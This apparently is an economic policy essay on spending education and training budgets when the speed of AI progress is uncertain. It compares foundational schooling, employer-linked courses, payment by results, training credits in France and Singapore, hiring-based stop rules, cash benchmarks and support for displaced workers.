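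The payoff of 90 for schooling under very fast progress is the most doubtful number in the table. It depends on reading, reasoning and handling money being worth a lot to people even if AI does most paid work. If a government counts only earnings, the payoff might be 40. Employer-linked training would then be the safest single choice, with a largest regret of 50, compared with 60 for schooling and 55 for the equal mix. The best plan would be to spend four-fifths on employer-linked training and keep a fifth in reserve, which would lower the largest regret to 40.

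With that lower figure, the forecasters' disagreement starts to affect which option is best. If very fast progress has a 20 percent chance, schooling still returns more on average than keeping the money in reserve. If it has more than a 50 percent chance, no option in the table does better than the reserve. Governments therefore have to decide what education is worth to someone who may never need it for a job, and they can't work that out from better forecasts of AI.

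### Spending a little first

The reserve is also more useful than the table suggests, because a government can spend it later. Suppose it waits until it knows how fast AI is progressing, and waiting reduces the return on any programme it then funds by a tenth. It would get 162 from the narrow course under slow progress, 117 from schooling under continuing progress and 100 from keeping the money under very fast progress. The largest regret would be only 18. No government will know the speed of progress that clearly, but partial knowledge would still help it choose.

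Economists call the value of being able to stop, change or expand a programme its option value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme costs 100 and is equally likely to return 180 or 40. A government that spends all 100 at once gains 80 or loses 60, an average gain of 10.

Now suppose the government spends 20 on a small version first and the other 80 only if that works. If the programme works, the government still gains 80. If it fails, the 20 returns 8 and the government loses 12. The average gain is (80 − 12) / 2 = 34, compared with 10 from spending everything at once, so the option to stop is worth 24.

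Delay reduces this advantage. In the successful case, the 80 spent later would return 144. If it returned only 96, a third less, starting small would be no better than spending everything at once. If AI reduced the value of the course to new trainees by about 13 percent a year, waiting three years for a trial's results would erase the advantage. In Peru, the follow-up survey of the online bootcamp could not begin until two years after the classes ended.

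A trial can also give the wrong result. If it correctly identified good and bad programmes 80 percent of the time, the average gain would fall from 34 to about 23. If poor measurement made it no better than tossing a coin, the gain would be 6, and the government would do better to skip the trial and spend the 100 at once.

Even an accurate trial shows only how well a course works with the AI of the time. A programme that succeeded in 2027 could fail in 2030, so the government needs to keep measuring results after expanding a programme and retain the power to stop it, which some colleges largely gave up by putting up new computer science buildings.

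The option value of waiting is greater for job courses than for early schooling. A ministry can put off a data entry course for two years and send adults to a different one later, but a seven-year-old can't wait for reading lessons until the ministry knows how quickly AI will improve.

### Build skills and adopt cheap AI

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* advises poorer countries to adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs. It considers building the most advanced models unrealistic for most of them in the near future, and it advises governments to provide reliable electricity, internet access and good schools first. The Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* treats foundational skills as a prerequisite for benefiting from AI, and recommends investing in advanced skills so that local firms can adapt it. A ministry that followed this advice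 would spend on basic education for everyone and on advanced digital skills for far fewer people.

Some countries have to fund a reliable power supply first. According to the World Bank (2026), nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. A national computing curriculum would achieve little in those schools.

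The Bank bases its optimism on a comparison of jobs at risk with jobs that AI could improve. In low- and middle-income countries, generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation but could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 percent, more than three times as many. In high-income countries the figures are much closer, at 14.2 and 18.7 percent.

These figures are based on the assumption that AI will keep helping workers in the jobs where it helps now. If AI learned to do a third of those jobs in poorer countries without human help, about 10 percent of jobs would be at risk and about 11 percent would benefit. The World Bank accepts that the most important effects may be unpredictable, and that much depends on whether AI spreads to manual work. The advice also assumes that workers will share in the gains, but employers can respond to higher productivity by hiring fewer people.

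AI is spreading much faster than a government can build schools and power lines. The World Bank estimates that electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The Bank presents this as a reason to hurry, and it is also a reason to start with tools that need little preparation, such as advice by voice call, because people could benefit from them before a school reform produced any graduates.

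### Put most of the money into foundational skills

A government could go further than the World Bank, put nearly all the money into foundational skills, and leave job-specific training to employers. The case for this is that no ministry can predict which jobs will exist in 2041, and foundational skills are useful in most jobs. Foundational schooling had the smallest regret of the single choices in the original table.

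This approach assumes that jobs will still exist for adaptable people to move into, and that they can learn those jobs cheaply when the time comes. It also assumes that extra money produces extra learning, but Peru's school laptops did not raise test scores.

Foundational schooling also does not help a 35-year-old clerk who loses a job next year. Employers may not help either, since a firm has little reason to retrain someone it no longer needs. According to the World Bank, employers or the learners themselves pay for most midcareer training. Public money for midcareer courses could therefore pay for training that would have happened anyway, unless a programme targets people who have neither an employer nor savings.

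### Prepare for a world where skills pay little

Some economists think AI may eventually leave little return to any skill. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025; summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026) describes an economy where machines do every task that growth depends on. People may still do other work, but living standards no longer depend on it. In Restrepo's model, a worker's pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. A course would raise pay only if it taught something that takes a lot of computing power to reproduce.

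In the scenarios by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh mentioned earlier, wages rise for a time and then fall. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), an earlier paper by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, examines what a government should do if wages collapse. The best policy in their model is to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, and to distribute income in other ways. Retraining those people for new jobs would instead keep them in work.

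These conclusions depend on how easily AI can replace people. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) presents a model in which wages fall if AI is a close substitute for human labour, and governments then need a basic income or a tax on AI. If AI mostly complements people, they can share the gains without mass unemployment. Restrepo's result also requires computing power to keep growing.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption by including the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that physical tasks are much harder for machines than mental ones. If physical work stays expensive to automate, people keep a share of national income even with unlimited computing power. But Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues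 instead that people will still have to set goals, check results and take legal responsibility. That work could be valuable and still employ few people, as the earlier discussion of checking showed.

Training can be worthwhile even if the skills lose their value within five years, as long as it repays its cost quickly. In the earlier payoff example, five years of the average gain are worth about $780 today, little more than half the cost of the course. But the Bangladeshi freelancing course repaid its cost in about 15 months.

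Cancelling training programmes would not save enough to pay for income support. Britain's £187 million TechFirst budget would give each of the country's roughly 34 million workers a single payment of about £5.50. A government that takes Restrepo's scenario seriously has to consider taxes and who owns the machines, which are much larger questions than how to spend the education budget.

Paying people is also hard without a reliable register and a way to send money to everyone on it. The World Bank notes that social insurance covers few people in most developing countries. Building a register and payment system would take years, as a school reform does. Both would also be useful if AI progress is slow, for example after a drought, so a government can start on them before it knows how much income support people will need.

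## Programme designs that limit the loss

A government that keeps paying for job training can limit its losses when a skill loses its value. It can teach narrow skills later, commit money for shorter periods, or require employers and training companies to contribute their own money, which gives them a reason to stop the training when jobs become scarce.

### Teach general subjects first

Narrow job skills help people start work sooner but may leave them less able to adapt when the work changes. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2017) tests for this trade-off by comparing the employment rates of people with vocational and general schooling at each age, using survey data from 11 countries. Young people with vocational schooling were more likely to have a job, but the advantage shrank with age and eventually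 reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries that rely on apprenticeships.

The survey covered each person only once, in the 1990s, so the older vocational graduates differed from the younger ones in more than age. They might have gone to worse schools, for example. The study therefore also used Austrian records of plant closures, which put people out of work however good they were at their jobs, and found a similar pattern.

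Vocational education can be worthwhile even if its graduates earn less later in life. Suppose a vocational graduate earns $2,000 a year more than a general one for 20 years, then $4,000 a year less for 25 years. Over the 45 years, the vocational graduate earns $60,000 less. But at a 5 percent discount rate, the early gains are worth about $24,900 today and the later losses about $21,200, so the vocational route is worth slightly more. At 3 percent, the general route is worth about $8,800 more. If AI brought the turning point forward from 20 years to 10, the general route would be worth about $25,000 more even at 5 percent.

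Trainees bear most of the risk of early specialisation, because a teenager who chooses a narrow course may not find out for decades whether it was a mistake. Postponing the choice costs the government little, but it helps only if the general teaching is good, since someone who leaves school at 18 with weak mathematics and no trade has gained nothing by waiting.

### Make employers choose and pay

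American "sectoral" programmes train low-wage workers for one industry, such as healthcare or IT, and work with its employers on what to teach. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the randomised trials and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training and that the gains lasted. These results are much better than most bootcamps achieved.

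The WorkAdvance trial enrolled 2,564 people between 2011 and 2013 with four providers in Tulsa, New York City and north-east Ohio. The earnings gains came largely from moving people into better-paid industries, not just from getting more of them into work. Schaberg and Greenberg (2019) report in *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* that in some cases the gains grew after the second year.

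WorkAdvance cost roughly $5,200 to $6,700 a person. If someone who would otherwise earn $15,000 a year takes a $6,000 course and earns 12 percent more, the bottom of the range, the gain is $1,800 a year. That repays the cost as long as the gain shrinks by less than 25 percent a year. The $1,400 course in the earlier example repays its cost only if its gain shrinks by less than 7.9 percent a year.

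Employers can also pay part of the cost. Year Up, which combines classes with internships at large companies, cost about $28,000 a person, and the companies that took interns paid more than half. If they no longer want the interns, they stop paying, so the programme's staff learn that demand has fallen long before an evaluation could show it. Katz and colleagues suggest that firms don't pay the full cost because they fear other firms will poach the people they train.

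WorkAdvance providers screened applicants before the lottery, so the results apply only to people who passed. A government that opened the same courses to everyone should expect smaller gains. The strongest provider, Per Scholas, taught IT support in New York, and AI now answers many of the routine questions that beginners on a helpdesk used to handle. A new trial of the same course might well show a smaller effect.

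Singapore's Place-and-Train scheme requires the employer to hire the worker before training starts. The state then pays up to 70 percent of the worker's salary during training, or 90 percent if the worker is 40 or over or has been unemployed for a long time. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme* covers about 17,900 people who joined between 2017 and 2022. Their wages were 2.5 percent higher than those of similar workers in the first year, and about 6 percent higher in each of the next four. Workers aged 40 and over gained more than younger ones.

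The evaluators matched participants to other workers on characteristics such as age, sector and past wages, but couldn't match them on whatever made an employer pick them. They also left out anyone who had worked at the new company for less than three months, which removed the placements that failed fastest. The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) reports the scheme's headline result, that about nine in ten participants stayed employed for at least 24 months. In the evaluation, 90.3 percent of participants were still in work at that point, compared with 86.6 percent of similar people who had just changed jobs, a difference of 3.7 percentage points.

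In Singapore's scheme the state still takes most of the risk. Paying 70 percent of a S$5,000 monthly salary for six months costs S$21,000, while a 6 percent raise on that salary gives the worker S$3,600 a year. The raise is worth more than the subsidy only if it shrinks by less than about 12 percent a year. Part of the subsidy also pays for ordinary work the firm would have wanted done anyway.

Asking firms to pay more seems fair, because they gain from training. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2021) found that labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent over two years in firms that sponsored an extra tenth of their local workers for training. But firms cut back on training in bad times. SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026) reports that the number of employers sending workers for subsidised training fell from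 24,000 in 2024 to 23,000 in 2025, as business confidence fell. A programme that depends wholly on employers will shrink in a recession, whether or not the skills it teaches have lost their value.

### Pay providers for results

Under payment by results, a training company receives part of its fee only when a trainee finds work or stays in it, so the company shares the government's loss if the jobs disappear. The ministry also learns about job prospects from the bids, because a company that expects few vacancies will ask for a higher fee or not bid at all.

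England's Skills Bootcamps, courses of up to 16 weeks in subjects such as coding and lorry driving, work partly this way. Mellor, in *Bootcamp 'outcomes' remained elusive in 2022-23, new figures show*, reports that 42,340 adults started one that year. Of these, 15,580 (37 percent) got a new job or apprenticeship, progressed in their current job or won new business, though the figure doesn't show how many would have done so without the course.

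The providers did not like carrying the risk. Mellor reports in *DfE boosted early bootcamp payments after provider complaints* that they told the Department for Education they felt they were teaching "for free", and that the department then paid them more upfront, which moved some of the risk back to the taxpayer. Small colleges must pay teachers months before the results money arrives, so a strict scheme favours large companies with savings.

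The best-known danger of paying providers for job outcomes is that they choose people who would have done well anyway. Suppose a ministry pays £2,000 for each trainee in work after six months, and teaching costs £1,000 a person. One applicant has a 70 percent chance of a job without the course and 75 percent with it. Another has a 20 percent chance without it and 40 percent with it. The provider can expect to make £500 on the first applicant and lose £200 on the second, though the course raises the second applicant's chance of a job by four times as much.

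Paying providers £3,750 for each job that a weaker applicant gets would make weaker and stronger applicants equally profitable to them. But the ministry has to define "weaker" by something it can check, such as a year out of work, and providers can still pick the most promising people within that group. Letting a job centre fill the places, or choosing applicants by lot, would be safer.

It's unclear how often training providers in England pick the learners who are easiest to help. FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, reports that learners from poorer areas on the 2021–22 courses were less likely to finish or to benefit. That gives providers a reason to avoid these learners, but doesn't show that they did so. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith studied an American job training system that rewarded local agencies for trainees'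 early results. They found that picking easy cases did little damage. The larger problem was that early results were a poor and sometimes misleading guide to the training's long-run effect.

That finding matters more when AI is improving quickly. A provider paid when a trainee has a job at six months has no financial reason to care whether the skill lasts three years. Delaying part of the fee until two years would help, though fewer companies could afford to wait.

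England will soon have a better idea of what some of these courses achieve. The Department for Education's *Evaluation of Skills Bootcamps 2022 to 2023 (wave 3)* makes a start with a survey of applicants who did not take part. NFER's *Evaluation of Generation UK's Skills Bootcamps* describes a stronger approach, a randomised trial with 18- to 25-year-olds who are not in work or education. NFER planned the trial's preparatory stage for March to July 2026.

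### Let learners choose

Training credits spread a government's spending across many skills, because thousands of people choose their own training and no ministry has to forecast which skill will be in demand. Learners bear the risk of choosing badly, and the state can still lose money to high prices and fraud.

In France, every worker has a training account that receives €500 a year, up to a total of €5,000. Low-skilled workers get €800 a year, up to €8,000. A 2018 reform lets workers spend the money directly through an app. *Rapport d'information sur la régulation du compte personnel de formation* (Capus, 2026), a report to the French Senate, puts the cost at about €2 billion a year, even though only about 3 percent of account holders use their money in any one year. If everyone did, the state would owe €89.4 billion.

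French workers often spent the money on training that planners trying to protect them from technological change would not have chosen. The ordinary driving licence was the most common purchase in 2025, according to *Les chiffres-clés* (2025) from Caisse des Dépôts, the public bank that runs the accounts. Only 17 percent of the year's courses led to a full professional qualification. A licence can help someone get a job, and it may hold its value better than a course in office software. But in the surveys Capus cites, many of the people learning to drive gave personal reasons.

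Nobody knows how much the French courses raised earnings. About 35 percent of jobseekers who took one were in work eight or nine months later, but there is no comparison group. Capus also reports that only 57 percent of those who enrolled passed their course, mainly because 35 percent dropped out.

Fraud grew after the reform. Some training companies paid account holders to sign up for courses that never took place, and criminals stole identities to spend other people's money. Others sold genuine courses at many times their cost. Capus puts the fraud at between €43 million and €250 million a year, or roughly 2 to 13 percent of spending. The authorities have since tightened identity checks, and the number of listed providers has fallen from over 20,000 to about 14,000.

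In 2024 the French government introduced a €100 charge per course for people using their personal training accounts, with exemptions for jobseekers and anyone whose employer or region contributes. In 2026 it capped what people could spend on short courses and careers assessments. Together with limits on driving lessons and on courses for people starting a business, these measures save about €950 million in a full year. But France compétences' *Le compte personnel de formation* (2026) reports that account users in 2024 were better educated than before, so the charge may have put off some of the people the scheme was most meant to reach. Capus recommends relaxing the caps when an employer, an industry body or a region pays a substantial share. These partners have covered only about 4 percent of the cost so far.

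Singapore has less trouble with the choice of courses but has struggled to get people to use their training credits. About 40 percent of eligible citizens used a S$500 top-up before it expired at the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Education's *Data on Profile of Persons with Forfeited SkillsFuture Credits* (2026). In its first year, 36,000 people used the S$4,000 credit for those aged 40 and over, spending an average of about S$670 each.

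Singapore's worst skills-funding fraud involved course subsidies rather than personal credits. In 2017 a criminal group used nine dormant companies to claim about S$39.9 million in training grants within six months, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Key Members Of Criminal Syndicate Convicted* (2021). The two leaders received prison sentences of almost 18 and 14 years. Any scheme that pays quickly for teaching that officials can't observe is open to similar fraud.

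SkillsFuture Singapore reports that 67 percent of surveyed learners credited their courses with advancing their careers. Evidence that training raises pay is weaker. Chia, Ang and Lee (2025), in *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore*, surveyed 2,004 people in both 2017 and 2021. Trained workers earned more than untrained ones, but comparing each full-time employee's pay with their own earlier pay showed a gain from training of only 0.3 percent, which could be chance. Training did improve job security for workers without a diploma, who were also the least likely to train. The study covers all organised courses, not only those paid for with credits.

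Longer courses may raise wages more than short ones. An earlier study by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry found that short modules raised wages by 0.8 percent in the following year, and full qualifications by 5.8 percent. Singapore now steers its mid-career credit towards longer courses and pays an allowance to people who take them. The Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025) reports that the country also launched over 100 career-change courses that year in areas such as AI. About half of the people who complete career-change courses find a new role within six months, but there is no comparison group.

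### Set a date to review the course, and a reason to stop it

A ministry can fund a course one year at a time and announce in advance what would end it. This uses the option value described in the last section. It also makes the course politically easier to stop, because officials agree on the rule before anyone's job depends on the course.

Singapore already makes courses requalify for funding. Since January 2025, a course has needed an attendance rate of at least 75 percent. Since June 2026, at least 75 percent of its learners must also answer a quality survey, and its ratings must not fall in the lowest group, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *Enhanced course renewal criteria and new measures for registered courses*. These rules can remove bad teaching, but a popular, well-taught course in a skill that nobody hires for would pass them. The Ministry of Manpower considers placement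 rates when it decides whether to keep funding its career-change courses, a test closer to what a government needs.

Placement rates, however, arrive late. According to the Department for Education's *Skills bootcamps starts, completions and outcomes*, final figures for England for courses in the 2024–25 financial year were due in the winter of 2026–27. A ministry that waited for them would have admitted at least one more year of students. Monthly payroll records of young people's hiring are available sooner.

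A workable rule might be to halve new places if the number of people under 26 starting work in the occupation stays 20 percent below its level at approval for two quarters in a row. The ministry should measure the fall against young people's hiring in other occupations, or an ordinary recession would cut places on every course at once. It should let existing students finish and set a rule for reopening places, because in a cobweb cycle the best time to start training people is during the slump.

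Such a rule works less well in small labour markets. If employers usually hire 100 young people a quarter, chance alone would produce a 20 percent fall about once in 44 quarters, and two such falls in a row would almost never happen. If they usually hire 25, chance would produce such a fall in nearly one quarter in five. Small regions would have to pool their figures or wait longer.

Providers bear the cost of early closure and will want higher fees for shorter contracts. Good teachers may also avoid a job that could end in six months. No trial has tested whether a hiring trigger would save more than it costs. However, a ministry could use past data to check which courses the trigger would have stopped and whether their graduates did badly.

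### Compare the course with cash

A course is worth its cost only if trainees gain more from it than they would from the money. McIntosh and Zeitlin tested this in Rwanda with an American-funded programme that prepared poor, underemployed young people for work. They randomly assigned people to training, cash, both or neither. In the cash group, they varied the size of the grants around the programme's expected cost per person, so that once they knew the actual cost, they could compare the training with a grant that cost the same.

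According to McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*, the training raised participants' productive hours, assets, savings and sense of well-being. But grants of equal cost improved all of these and also raised income, consumption and wealth. The training did better only in teaching business knowledge. Giving people both had no more effect than the sum of the two, and the results were similar for men and women and for richer and poorer participants.

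A trial with only an untreated comparison group would have counted the programme as a success. Cash also removes the risk that the state will choose a skill that AI makes obsolete, because recipients can spend the money on a sewing machine, school fees or a course, and can change plans the next year.

However, the trial followed people for less than two years and tested general work preparation, not a technical course with a job attached. Training could catch up later if its gains lasted and the cash ran out. Poor people with good uses for a few hundred dollars may also gain more from cash than an unemployed office worker in Europe would. I would use cash as the standard each large programme has to beat, not as a reason to cancel them all. Adding a cash group to a trial that is already running costs little more than the grants.

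### Help people after they lose a job

A government can also wait until people lose their jobs, then offer them income support, retraining or help finding work. It then spends money on people whose skills have already lost value and does not have to predict who they will be.

Retraining seems to help many workers whose occupations are exposed to AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 1.6 million spells in American public training programmes between 2012 and 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Workers from highly exposed occupations gained from training, though about 25 percent less than workers from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for AI-heavy jobs gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training, which is a reason for ministries to be cautious about rushing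 to open AI courses.

The updated version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, is more encouraging. It found that the gain for highly exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mostly because people moved into work less exposed to AI. But people who choose training may be more determined than those who only want help finding a job. The 2025 version also links the best results to years when employers were short of workers, which are not the years when a government would most need the programme.

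Most workers in jobs highly exposed to AI may not need much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, and 23.9 million of them are better able than the typical worker to manage a change of job. About 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to cope. Concentrating programmes on these workers would cost far less than retraining everyone whose job AI might change.

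Income support gives people time to train. Singapore pays half of previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, to people aged 40 and over who study full-time on an approved long course, for up to 24 months over a lifetime. This offsets some of the lost earnings that make long courses unaffordable, but the state loses more if the new skill stops being valuable. Help with job search costs less, though in the French experiment much of its early benefit came at the expense of other jobseekers.

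Support that starts only when people lose their jobs has a serious gap. American firms have reduced the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI mainly by not hiring them, so many of those affected have never had a job to lose. A redundancy scheme would also miss a Filipino call-centre worker whose employer has suspended the job for six months without ending it. Eligibility should therefore cover first-time jobseekers and suspended workers.

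### Three kinds of country

The table gives a judgement of how useful each design would be in a rich country, an outsourcing hub such as the Philippines, and a low-income country with weak schools.

| Design | Rich country | Outsourcing hub | Low-income country with weak schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General subjects first | Useful, mostly in place | High priority | Highest priority |
| Employers choose and pay | Best route for job courses | Best route for job courses | Only where firms are hiring |
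| Payment by results | For part of the fee | For part of the fee | Difficult, as much work is informal |
| Personal credits | Only with a second funder | Low priority | Low priority |
| Hiring triggers | Practical now | Most urgent | Needs better data first |
| Cash as the standard to beat | For courses aimed at poor people | For public courses without an employer | For every large programme |
| Help after job loss | High priority | Must cover suspended workers | Needs a payment system first |

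A rich country has most of what these designs need, including payroll records, a benefits system and many employers who could share the cost. It could pay for job courses mainly where a firm has put in money, hold back part of the provider's fee, and allocate places by lottery when there are too many applicants. Its main difficulty would be helping people whom neither employers nor providers want to take. The state has to accept more of the risk for these people by paying more for each job they find.

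Employers in an outsourcing hub may be willing to join a training scheme, but they all sell similar services to the same few foreign markets. If AI reduces demand for call centres, they could all withdraw at once. Matching what firms spend would still be better than the ministry paying for training by itself. The ministry could ask the trade body to report the number of new hires without experience every quarter, as well as total headcount. It should also keep funding general teaching, especially in mathematics and writing, for trainees who will have to leave the industry.

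In a low-income country with weak schools, few firms can promise jobs, and many people work informally, without payroll records. Training credits would mostly benefit those who already read well enough to choose a course. Better teaching of reading and mathematics should come first, with small employer-led courses where vacancies exist. Before expanding any other adult programme, the government should test it against a cash grant of the same cost. The grants would need a payment system, which could later deliver income support.
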